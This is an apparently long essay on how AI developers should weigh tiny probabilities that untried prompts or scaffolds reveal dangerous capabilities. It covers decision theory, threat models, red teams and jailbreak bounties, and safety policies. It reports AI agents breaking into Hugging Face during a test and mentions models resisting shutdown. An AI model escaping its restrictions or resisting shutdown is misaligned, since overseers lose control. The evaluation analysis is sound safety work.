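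Barrington shows that the problem can arise even when nobody describes the case perversely. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and each commander ignores probabilities below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians in it. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Boris has to count his risk, but Doris can ignore hers because it is split into two risks of 0.2%.

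Lowering the threshold when there are more outcomes doesn't help. Suppose the chance of an accident is just below the threshold, and a commander whose test goes well will win one of a thousand different prizes. For the prizes to count, the threshold has to drop below the chance of each one. The accident then counts too, so a test that was permissible becomes forbidden just because a prize was offered.

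The same thing happens with prompts. Let the threshold be 10^-9, and suppose there are a billion untried prompts, each with an independent 10^-10 chance of unlocking a catastrophe. A developer who considers them one at a time ignores every one. But the chance that none of them works is

(1 − 10^-10)^1,000,000,000 ≈ e^-0.1 ≈ 0.905,

so the chance that at least one works is about 9.5%. If everyone's life is at stake, the developer is ignoring an expected loss of $7.6 quadrillion.

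The stopping rule gives equally strange results. A test round of five of these prompts has a p of 5 × 10^-10. This is below the threshold, so the developer counts the round as worth nothing, even though p × L is $40 million. A round of 20 prompts has a p of 2 × 10^-9, so the developer counts its full value of $160 million. Whether testing is worthwhile shouldn't depend on how many prompts the testers put in a batch.

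The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell raised a similar problem about an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth. Rethink Priorities retells it with a billion missiles, each with a tiny chance of knocking the asteroid off course. If that chance is 1 in a billion and independent for each missile, firing them all gives about a 63% chance of survival. But if everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires a missile.

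Defenders of thresholds can reply that people should consider the chance that the whole group succeeds. This has a drawback when the missiles belong to strangers, because each owner's decision then depends on how many other people have missiles, including people too far away to influence. The developer avoids this problem because a single decision to release the model exposes the world to all one billion prompts. The developer should therefore compare the threshold with 9.5%, a probability nobody would ignore.

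However, the 9.5% depends on the prompts being independent. Kosonen makes this point about a huge number of people who all meet the same mugger. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so the chance that at least one of them gets the reward stays small, however many of them pay. Similarly, if there is a 10^-10 chance that the model has the dangerous skill, and any of the prompts would bring it out, the chance that at least one works is still only 10^-10. Real prompts are probably somewhere in between, since they are different requests to the same model. The developer therefore has to directly estimate the chance that at least one works.

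### Cutting off the tails

A discounter might try to avoid the division problem by counting equally good outcomes as one. If each of the billion prompts would cause exactly the same number of deaths, their chances then add up to 9.5%. But if one would cause 1,000,001 deaths, another 1,000,002, and so on, the outcomes are separate again, and the developer is in Doris's position.

Simple thresholds also have a problem with improvements. Kosonen compares two lotteries for someone who ignores probabilities below 3%.

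| | Chance of $100 | Chance of $10 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| Lottery B | 2% | 49% | 49% |

Lottery B is the same as lottery A, except that a 1% chance of $10 becomes a 1% chance of $100, so B is better. But someone who ignores the chance of $100 in both lotteries will prefer A, because it has a higher chance of $10. The same person could prefer an AI model whose worst failures would kill more people, if the higher death toll moved those failures into a category too improbable to count.

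Tail discounting avoids both problems. You rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and cut a slice off each end whose total probability equals the threshold. With the billion prompts, the catastrophes at the bad end have a total probability of 9.5%. Cutting off the worst billionth leaves this almost unchanged, even if every prompt would kill a different number of people.

Tail discounting handles the very worst outcomes badly, though. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and a 10^-10 chance of killing everyone. With a threshold of 10^-9, the developer ignores human extinction entirely, although it adds $8 million to the expected loss, eight times the price of another round of testing. The developer would still ignore it if it were a trillion times worse. People test for dangerous capabilities largely because of outcomes like this, so a rule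 that ignores them no matter how bad they are needs a very strong justification.

Whether extinction falls in the tail also depends on what the developer ranks. Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance that a war or an asteroid will kill everyone, whatever the developer does. If the developer ranks whole futures, the chance of extinction is then much larger than the worst billionth, so the developer ignores only part of it and counts the extra 10^-10 from releasing the model in full. Kosonen similarly argues that in Pascal's mugging, a tail discounter who already has a reasonable chance of something as good as the mugger's reward should hand over the money.

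Kosonen also describes versions that rank changes from a baseline, such as a future in which the developer never releases the model. In these versions, the extra 10^-10 falls in the tail again, and the developer ignores it. So the decision depends on which version the developer uses, and testing the model can't show which one is right.

### Paying to disable the recall switch

Tail discounters can also end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Kosonen starts with a choice between getting nothing and tossing a coin that either wins you $1 or loses you $1 million. Nearly everyone would choose nothing. Now suppose you have a 2% chance of facing this choice and otherwise get $1. Planning to toss the coin gives you a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million, while planning to take nothing gives you a 98% chance of $1.

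Someone who cuts off the worst 1% of outcomes doesn't count the loss of $1 million, so planning to toss the coin looks slightly better. But if the 2% chance comes up, the loss has a 50% probability, so they will refuse to toss. A trader who knows this can give them the package that includes the coin toss, then charge them a fraction of a cent to remove their option to back out. They could have kept the same package for nothing by never backing out. Philosophers call this a money pump.

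The same reasoning leads to a frightening decision about AI. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $10 billion, and that there is a 2 in a billion chance of a warning sign appearing afterwards. If it appears, leaving the model in use has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Using a recall switch would prevent this, but at the cost of the $10 billion. A developer who ignores the worst billionth of outcomes doesn't count the catastrophe, however bad it would be. To that developer, the switch seems only to create a chance of losing the $10 billion, so before release the developer would pay nearly $10 to have it disabled.

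The developer could avoid paying by making a plan and sticking to it, but that plan would mean leaving the model in use after the warning sign, despite a 50% chance of catastrophe. Kosonen seems right to reject this solution.

But people who count every possibility in full are also vulnerable to money pumps, so money pumps are not a reason to test forever. Someone with no cap on value thinks a new St Petersburg ticket is better than any prize it could pay. After winning a prize, they would trade it plus $100 for a new ticket. If they knew this in advance, they would pay $50 to prevent the trade. Someone who maximises expected utility with a cap is not vulnerable to either money pump, which is another reason to prefer a cap to a threshold.

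### Snow in Los Angeles

Low probability may not be the main problem with the mugger's offer. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two long shots. A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and will release it in exchange for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. A shifty man wants the same change to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, but would accept the warlord's and refuse the man's. A probability threshold can't explain this if the two probabilities are about the same.

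Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits what we know about the weather, whereas if the magic worked, we would have to abandon our understanding of the world. So Kaczmarek first considers letting people ignore any outcome that would require a large enough change to that understanding. But people are often unsure which account of the world to start from. Suppose a device in your garage will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and you think each is 50% likely. The disaster is so far-fetched on the rival theory that the average over both theories might still be far-fetched enough to ignore. The rule would then let you ignore a 50% chance of destroying the world, when nobody should turn on such a device.

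Kaczmarek therefore defines an outlandish outcome as one that happens only if you're wrong to doubt some account of the world that you hardly believe, where all such accounts together get only a tiny share of your confidence. Rational people may ignore these outcomes, but they don't have to. This definition relies on probability again, so it also brings back the question of how small a probability must be to count as tiny. But under this definition you add up the probabilities of all the far-fetched accounts before asking whether they are negligible, so the trick that worked on Doris doesn't work here.

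By this standard, an untried prompt that reveals a hidden skill is like snow in Los Angeles. Testers have seen hidden skills emerge before, as when a new scaffold let GPT-4 Turbo exploit far more buffer overflows. Another such discovery wouldn't require anyone to revise their understanding of language models. The developer therefore can't ignore the prompt, even if its chance of working is tiny.

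Some of the harms, though, are as outlandish as the mugger's magic, such as a model torturing 10^100 beings in other universes. Kaczmarek points out that, given our understanding of the world, there is an upper bound on what any one person can do, and the same presumably holds for a model. This gives the developer a reason to exclude the unlimited losses that made the break-even probability zero. But a pandemic that kills billions doesn't require new laws of nature, so the threshold of 1 in 80 billion remains unless the developer gives almost no credence to any account of how a model could help cause one.

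Kaczmarek's policy may also be open to a money pump. Kosonen describes one for people who ignore whatever they know to be false. They think they know that a lottery ticket needing seven correct numbers won't win, so they prefer one that pays a modest prize for five. If they then learn that five of their numbers are right, they will no longer be sure that the other two are wrong, and will want to swap for the seven-number ticket. Since they now prefer the five-number ticket, they would pay to prevent that swap. Kaczmarek's policy seems to have the same weakness, because evidence such as a hole in the sky could make an outlandish story credible.

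### When the evidence is too coarse

Rethink Priorities defends rounding down for a different reason. It argues that people may ignore a small chance when their evidence is too coarse to tell it apart from zero. A roulette player at an honest casino knows that the chance of any given number is 1 in 38, but the chance that the mugger is telling the truth isn't known this precisely, because it reflects uncertainty about what the world is like. Rethink Priorities leaves open whether people should ever ignore a small chance that they know precisely.

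Monton gives another reason to ignore tiny probabilities, which is that they are too imprecise to compare. He calls such probabilities amorphous. Weather forecasters may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%, and tiny probabilities are usually much harder to tell apart. Suppose a mugger offers you $1 billion for your wallet, but a second mugger may offer $2 billion if you still have it. To maximise expected value, you would have to know whether the chance that the second mugger exists and pays is more than half the chance that the first pays, and nobody has evidence that precise.

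On this view the threshold is less arbitrary, because it is the point at which the evidence runs out. Rethink Priorities admits that some arbitrariness remains, since people still have to decide how poor the evidence must be. It also doesn't always recommend rounding down. If you can tell from the evidence only that a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is between zero and 1 in 900 million, you should fire, because wasting a missile is a much smaller mistake than letting everyone die. Rounding down makes more sense when there are tiny chances on both sides, such as the chance that a terrorist steals the missile and uses it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

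This distinction helps with decisions about testing. Suppose the evidence leaves p for the next round somewhere between zero and 1 in a million. If the round costs $1 million and delays nothing, the developer should run it, because wrongly skipping it could do far more harm than wrongly running it. Withholding the model forever could also do great harm, so in that decision the developer has good reason to ignore the tiny, unsupported probabilities on both sides and rely on the rest of the evidence.

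This reasoning is weakest when repeated, because each small round of testing looks worthwhile by itself and a developer who keeps reasoning this way will never finish. Once the delays add up, serious losses are possible on both sides, but Rethink Priorities gives no rule for identifying the round when this happens.

### Asking for a mechanism

A stricter policy is to ignore any danger until someone can explain how it would happen, or at least offer some evidence for it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for something close to this in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by using a well-tested theory, as astronomers do to predict an asteroid's path. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for human extinction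 caused by AI, so the published probabilities are personal guesses, and that nobody can check the guessers' record on events this rare. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

Their objection applies even more strongly to a probability of 1 in 80 billion. If someone made up that probability, multiplying it by $8 × 10^16 doesn't make it any better supported.

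They accept that AI can do harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they expect capabilities to keep advancing quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. This fits the earlier argument, because better hospitals and more secure software would limit the damage whichever prompt turned out to unlock a dangerous capability, and we can tell they are useful without knowing p.

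But the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Releasing it without another test means acting as if p is below c / L, even if the developer refuses to name a figure. Policies that are good whatever the value of p also don't settle how many rounds of testing to run, since that depends on p.

Requiring a mechanism is also too strict, because people often discover an effect before they understand it. Rethink Priorities mentions CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nobody anticipated the damage, which scientists discovered only decades later. A regulator who insisted on a mechanism or on specific evidence of harm would have approved CFCs. Similarly, when researchers raised a language model's mathematics scores by training just 13 numbers, they could offer only a tentative explanation afterwards of why so few were enough. A developer who had waited for an explanation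 would have missed the skill.

Asking for some evidence, with or without a mechanism, is more reasonable. Past surprises from new scaffolds would count as evidence, even if nobody knows how the next scaffold will work. Evidence that the developer could easily have found must also count, much as courts ask what a defendant should have foreseen. Otherwise a developer could justify ignoring a possible danger by not testing for it.

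Many new prompts and scaffolds have raised models' test scores, but none has turned an apparently harmless model into something that killed billions of people. For a prompt to do that, the skill it revealed would have to be dangerous outside a test, someone would have to find the prompt and want to use it, and every other defence would have to fail. A developer can reasonably ask for evidence about each of these conditions separately.

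## Limiting tests to named threats and realistic attackers

Developers and lawmakers usually ask whether certain people, with a certain amount of money, skill and time, could use a model to do a certain kind of harm. They rarely ask whether any prompt at all could make the model dangerous. Testers use the term "threat model" for a description of who would cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps.

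Limiting tests in this way makes most untried prompts irrelevant. In the earlier example, a skill is hidden behind a password of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion such passwords, so someone who tries 1,000 a day for a year has about a 1 in 570,000 chance of finding the right one. An attacker who can retrain the model may not need the password at all, so whether the hidden skill matters depends on which attackers the developer has in mind.

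### Choosing the threats

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions that a danger must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must have been unable to cause it with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that three kinds of capability qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

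Requiring a causal path rules out the mugger's magic, as does the policy of ignoring unsupported possibilities. It is harder to defend requiring that a danger be measurable, because a danger is no smaller when nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list of dangers to research further, which includes both help with nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown.

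Most of the thresholds for weapons also specify an attacker. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. It can reach the "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a similar distinction. For known weapons, Anthropic considers people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and for new ones, a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities.

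A tester playing the novice can therefore leave out prompts that only a virologist could write, unless a virologist has posted them online. The AI Security Institute also considers how well different attackers could judge the model's answers, and whether they could afford the computing power for a scaffold that runs many copies of the model. A novice who can't tell a working recipe from a plausible but wrong one gets less help from the same model than an expert does.

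### What people extract and what inputs unlock

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* "Human-bounding elicitation" sets an upper limit on what a person could get from a model by prompting it, building a scaffold for it or retraining it. "Generalization-bounding elicitation" sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something in ordinary use triggers dangerous behaviour.

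A threat can come from a person, such as a terrorist who asks for help with a virus, or from the model itself. For example, a company's coding agent might respond to an unusual error message by attacking another company's computers without being asked. In both cases the developer tests with a substitute that should be at least as dangerous as the real thing. The substitute for a human attacker is a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker's part, and the substitute for the model is a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could.

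Naming realistic attackers helps mainly with the first kind. It doesn't narrow the inputs that might set off the coding agent, which come from millions of people who mean no harm and from whatever files and web pages the agent reads. For those inputs, the developer has to argue that the test inputs are enough like the real ones, which is harder to show.

### Is the red team good enough?

For human attackers, Clymer thinks the question is mostly how the red team's labour and skill compare with the attackers'. If a red team more capable than the people it stands in for can't get dangerous help from the model, those people probably can't either. Redwood Research's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and would probably be more skilled.

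Testers' effort should be compared with that of all attackers combined. A hundred testers working for three months put in 25 years of labour, far more than one attacker could in a year. But 50 attackers working separately for a year would put in 50 years, and only one of them has to succeed. If they didn't talk to each other, though, they would repeat one another's failures, so their 50 years may be worth much less than 50 years of a team's work.

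No red team is as capable as everyone in the world who builds scaffolds and studies prompts combined. Clymer argues that it doesn't need to be, because lone attackers depend on what those people publish, and the red team can read the same publications. This seems right for lone attackers, but it is less convincing for a government programme that develops its own methods and keeps them secret.

Anthropic has tried a comparison of this kind. It pays outsiders "bug bounties" for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its hundreds of bounty hunters combined. It built an automated red-teaming system and compared its findings with those from bounties on its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September. In October, Anthropic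 announced that it had met the goal. Anthropic was judging its own work, and the exercise measured skill at getting round safeguards, which isn't quite the same as finding latent capabilities. But the result is much better evidence than a count of testers. Anthropic had also acknowledged that future attackers might be more sophisticated than any it could simulate with its existing methods.

### What the policies and laws require

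Company policies came first, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm.

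The table compares how much effort each text requires from testers, how much room it leaves for error, and which risks it covers. Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) in February 2026, but the table includes it because its testing clause is unusually specific.

| Text | Elicitation effort | Safety margin | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Approximate what the attacker in the threat model could extract, using the best available scaffolds | No fixed figure, but one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound | Severe harms with a plausible causal path |
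| Anthropic's version 2.2 (2025) | Match realistic attackers, including their scaffolds, retraining and expert prompts | Headroom for improvements in the months after testing | The most likely and consequential threats |
| Anthropic's version 3.4 (2026) | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | No fixed figure; developers should make a strong argument for safety | Named threats from realistic teams |
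| Google's framework (2025) | Add the scaffolds that people are likely to build | Alerts meant to go off before a model reaches the critical level | The main foreseeable paths to severe harm |
| EU Code (2025) | State-of-the-art methods that at least match realistic misusers | Required, with the size left to the developer | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act (2025) | Left to the developer's published framework | None specified | Foreseeable and material risks |

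None of these texts requires testers to try every prompt. Under the strictest clauses, testers must do about as well as a capable attacker, which they can achieve. Anthropic's 2025 policy also required testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal the model, and therefore to test a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Newer texts are sometimes less exacting. In version 3.4, Anthropic explains that it can't yet describe in detail which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead. This is more flexible, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the testers tried hard enough. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its framework as still the foundation of its approach and explained how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting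 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August.

California's law leaves most of the detail to the companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. We assumed earlier that a single round of testing costs $1 million, so the fine alone gives a large company little reason to run another. The fine also gives the company a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to violate.

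### Margins and foreseeable risks

A safety margin allows for what the testers missed and what attackers will learn later. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a margin for methods that a moderately resourced group could use in the months after testing, but not for "surprising advances". Anthropic admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

An earlier version of the policy included a sixfold safety buffer, measured in training compute. In the policy's published history, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't give confident predictions. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques such as generating several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low. But better elicitation can improve a model's performance by as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute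 would, so a sixfold buffer might not be enough if testers overlooked a good technique.

Limiting the rules to foreseeable risks excludes the most extravagant threats, such as harm to beings in other universes, which is not foreseeable in any ordinary sense. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

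The risk from an untried prompt may well be foreseeable. Nobody can foresee the prompt's exact wording, but a careful developer who knows how often new scaffolds have raised test scores should expect further gains. A developer whose model hacked a hospital with the help of a slightly better scaffold could hardly claim to be surprised. But presumably no court would call a foreseeable risk "material" at 1 in 80 billion, the break-even probability for a disaster that kills everyone.

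Courts use foreseeability because it seems unfair to blame people for what they had no way to anticipate. That is a good reason to limit blame, but it doesn't show that unforeseeable dangers are unlikely, or that a developer who wants to prevent them should ignore them.

### Testing again as methods improve

Even an excellent red team can test only with the methods that exist at the time. Clymer therefore suggests forecasting how methods will improve and repeating the tests as they do. In each round, the developer treats the model, its tools and the attackers' methods as fixed, then runs another round when these have changed enough to matter. If a new scaffold makes the model dangerous, the developer can then restrict access to the model.

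Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training compute, or when six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Testers also had to forecast informally how much scores might rise before the next round. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months to six after one set of tests finished three days late because the testers were improving their elicitation, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. Version 3.4 of the policy requires a report every three to six months on the risks of all Anthropic's publicly deployed models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI plans to combine cheap, frequent tests with rarer and more rigorous "Deep Dives".

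If a developer keeps testing a model after release, it needs good evidence at release that attackers won't find a working prompt before the next round, rather than proof that no prompt will ever work. At $1 million a round and two rounds a year, a model in use for three years would need $6 million of further testing, which would end when the developer retired the model.

If new methods appear at random times and the developer tests every six months, a dangerous one will be in circulation for three months on average before the next round. The developer could shorten this delay by also testing whenever someone publishes an important new method. Retesting comes too late if the first successful attack has already done irreversible harm, so the developer also needs some protection between tests.

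### Acting as if the capability were there

Sometimes tests find no clear evidence of a dangerous capability but leave too much doubt to rule it out. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat such a model as though it had passed the threshold. Anthropic applied this reasoning to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain biological or similar weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. So it released the model with stronger protections, including tighter security against theft and software that blocks dangerous answers.

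OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as having reached the High level, although it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Such doubts have become more common as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but found this increasingly difficult to establish. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, though its policy required one only for models that had passed that threshold.

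In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. In this case, further tests showed that the doubt was justified. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

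The 2025 policy asked Anthropic to show only that a model was *unlikely* to reach a threshold, which is a far weaker demand than certainty. Adding safeguards because a threshold can't be ruled out is therefore less like Pascal paying his mugger than it sounds. The developers also had evidence, since their models were getting closer to the thresholds, and they were paying for safeguards that let them release the model.

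Whether the payment is sensible depends on its price. Let q be the chance that an unprotected release leads to a disaster, L the loss, r the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and s its cost. The safeguard is worth buying if

q × r × L > s.

Suppose the safeguard costs $100 million and removes 90% of the risk, and the disaster would cost $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The safeguard is then worth buying if q is above 1 in 1,800. A developer whose tests have left real doubt could easily think q is higher than that. Buying the safeguard would be more like buying fire insurance than paying Pascal's mugger, because the developer wouldn't need to imagine the end of the world to justify the expense.

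If the disaster would kill everyone, the threshold falls to 1 in 720 million. Pascal's mugging then seems to be a problem again, but several layers of protection can reduce the risk quickly. Suppose that q is 1 in a million, so that the expected loss is $80 billion, and that each layer costs $100 million and stops 90% of what gets past the others. The first layer averts $72 billion of expected loss, the second $7.2 billion and the third $720 million. A fourth would avert only $72 million, less than its cost, so the developer should stop after spending $300 million. If L had no limit, the developer would keep adding layers forever.

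This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but real ones may not. A jailbreak that works on the model might also get past the software that checks its answers, especially if both were trained on similar examples. Developers also can't prove that no jailbreak will work, so part of the original problem remains. But an attacker now has to find a prompt that unlocks the skill and gets past the safeguards, preferably before anyone notices the attempts. Unlike Pascal, the developer can watch for those attempts, ban the user and repair the weakness.

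Protection isn't always cheap, either. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If a company spent $10 billion on the computing involved, monitoring would add $2 billion, and the risk of the same $200 billion disaster would justify that expense only if q were above about 1 in 90. If no adequate safeguard exists, the remaining option is to stop. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development of a model at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's original policy similarly committed it to pausing if it couldn't protect a model adequately. In version 3.4, however, Anthropic declines to commit unilaterally to all the standards it recommends for the industry, partly because less careful developers might carry on.

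On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That pause can end if safety measures catch up, but a developer who paused because some untried prompt might reveal a dangerous capability would never have grounds to resume, since there would always be more prompts to try.

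### Threats that nobody named

A test built around a list of threats will probably miss whatever isn't on the list. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The study measures what companies promised in 2025 documents, so a company could be doing better in practice.

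Anthropic's 2025 policy required a compelling case that no untested threat posed a substantial risk. But a developer can't prove that its list of threats is complete, just as it can't prove that every untried prompt would fail. Even a known threat can lack a threshold. The same policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because Anthropic didn't think it understood the danger well enough.

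The list of attackers can be incomplete too. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's framework had mentioned that a model might escape the restrictions on its activity, but it left long-range autonomy, the ability to do this without human direction, for further research and set no threshold for it. A red team that only imitated human criminals might never have tested for an attack by the agents themselves.

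One remedy is to spend part of the testing budget on exploration, with testers free to follow up anything odd. The EU Code asks for some open-ended testing like this. A developer can't calculate its value in advance, because nobody can estimate p and L for a danger that hasn't been described. But a fixed share of the budget, say a tenth, would limit the spending, and any new threat the testers found could be added to the list for every later model.

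### When the weights are public

Clymer's comparison and the repeated tests work best when the model stays on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that publishing a model's weights might make its red-teaming standard difficult or impossible to meet.

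Time also matters more, because later tests can reveal a danger but can't remove the copies. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each six-month period that somebody publishes a method which makes the model dangerous. A developer who hosts the model can look for this twice a year and restrict access after the first bad result. A developer who publishes the weights has to consider everything that people might invent while copies remain in use. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such method is

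1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

The harm may be smaller by then, since defences will have improved and attackers may prefer newer models. But the developer has to judge this before publishing the weights. Future attackers will have better methods, and perhaps better AI models to help them write prompts, so it isn't enough to compare a red team with today's lone attackers. A developer could first host the model for a year, let outsiders attack it, and release the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. This would provide more evidence about the methods available that year, but not about methods developed over the following nine years.

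Stealing a model has much the same effect as publishing it. The security standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to stop criminals and terrorist groups, but it didn't cover governments that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic reasoned that further tests should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase those governments' ability to do harm. So the decision about which thieves to guard against also depended on tests that might have missed a latent capability.

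## Estimating the chance that an untested prompt works

Testers have a fair amount of evidence about how often tests miss a latent capability, because researchers keep retesting the same models with better prompts, better scaffolds and higher token limits. If misses are common, the fear of an untested prompt may not be a Pascal's mugging. Developers can then treat it like other risks, estimating the probability and acting on the estimate.

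*The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2009), published two years after the mugging, criticises people who dismiss a gamble as another Pascal's wager because its payoff is huge. The size of the reward isn't the wager's flaw. A huge reward doesn't make the chance of getting it small or guarantee that some opposite possibility will cancel it out. One example is cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope of reviving them later, which Yudkowsky thinks has a substantial chance of working. Someone who disagrees has to argue that freezing and reviving people is unlikely to work, not just point out that a second life would be very valuable.

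A person who worries that an untried prompt could help kill millions of people has described a large loss but has not said how likely it is. To estimate that, we have to look at what happens when people try new prompts.

### What better methods added to older models

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed many different techniques and tried to put their gains on one scale. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times as much computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computing power. So the tools had a compute-equivalent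 gain of more than 20 on those questions.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests |
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions |
| A scaffold that plans, remembers and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a programming test |
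| Generating 100 answers and letting a second model choose | More than 26 on a mathematics test |

Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers, mostly the ones that introduced each technique, rather than running their own experiments. People who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. The figures are also too old to be a good guide to how much the next prompt will help. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a tester who adds these techniques today presumably improves the results much less.

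### Abilities that tests missed in 2026

Large gains still happen, though. In the clearest recent case, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had scored 0.4%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had looked for the causes of such low scores in the models' reasoning. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed the first level with a wrong theory of the rules, then carried the theory into the second level and never recovered. That account may well be correct, but OpenAI later traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble to the scaffold, so the test setup caused part of the failure. OpenAI adds that low scores on another public benchmark had surprised it in the same way before.

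ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, now tests models with two scaffolds. In the standard one, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it keeps its private reasoning, and long conversations are summarised. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the first scaffold and 99.9% with the second, which also cost less to run. When ARC Prize set the model to use little reasoning, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. A tester who saw only the 17.5% score would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

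Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Prime Agent* an even larger jump on the same benchmark, from 30% to 95.5%, with a scaffold that lets a model write programs and send work to copies of itself. However, the 30% came from someone else's test, and their own runs with the usual scaffolds scored below the published results, so they don't claim to have isolated the scaffold's effect.

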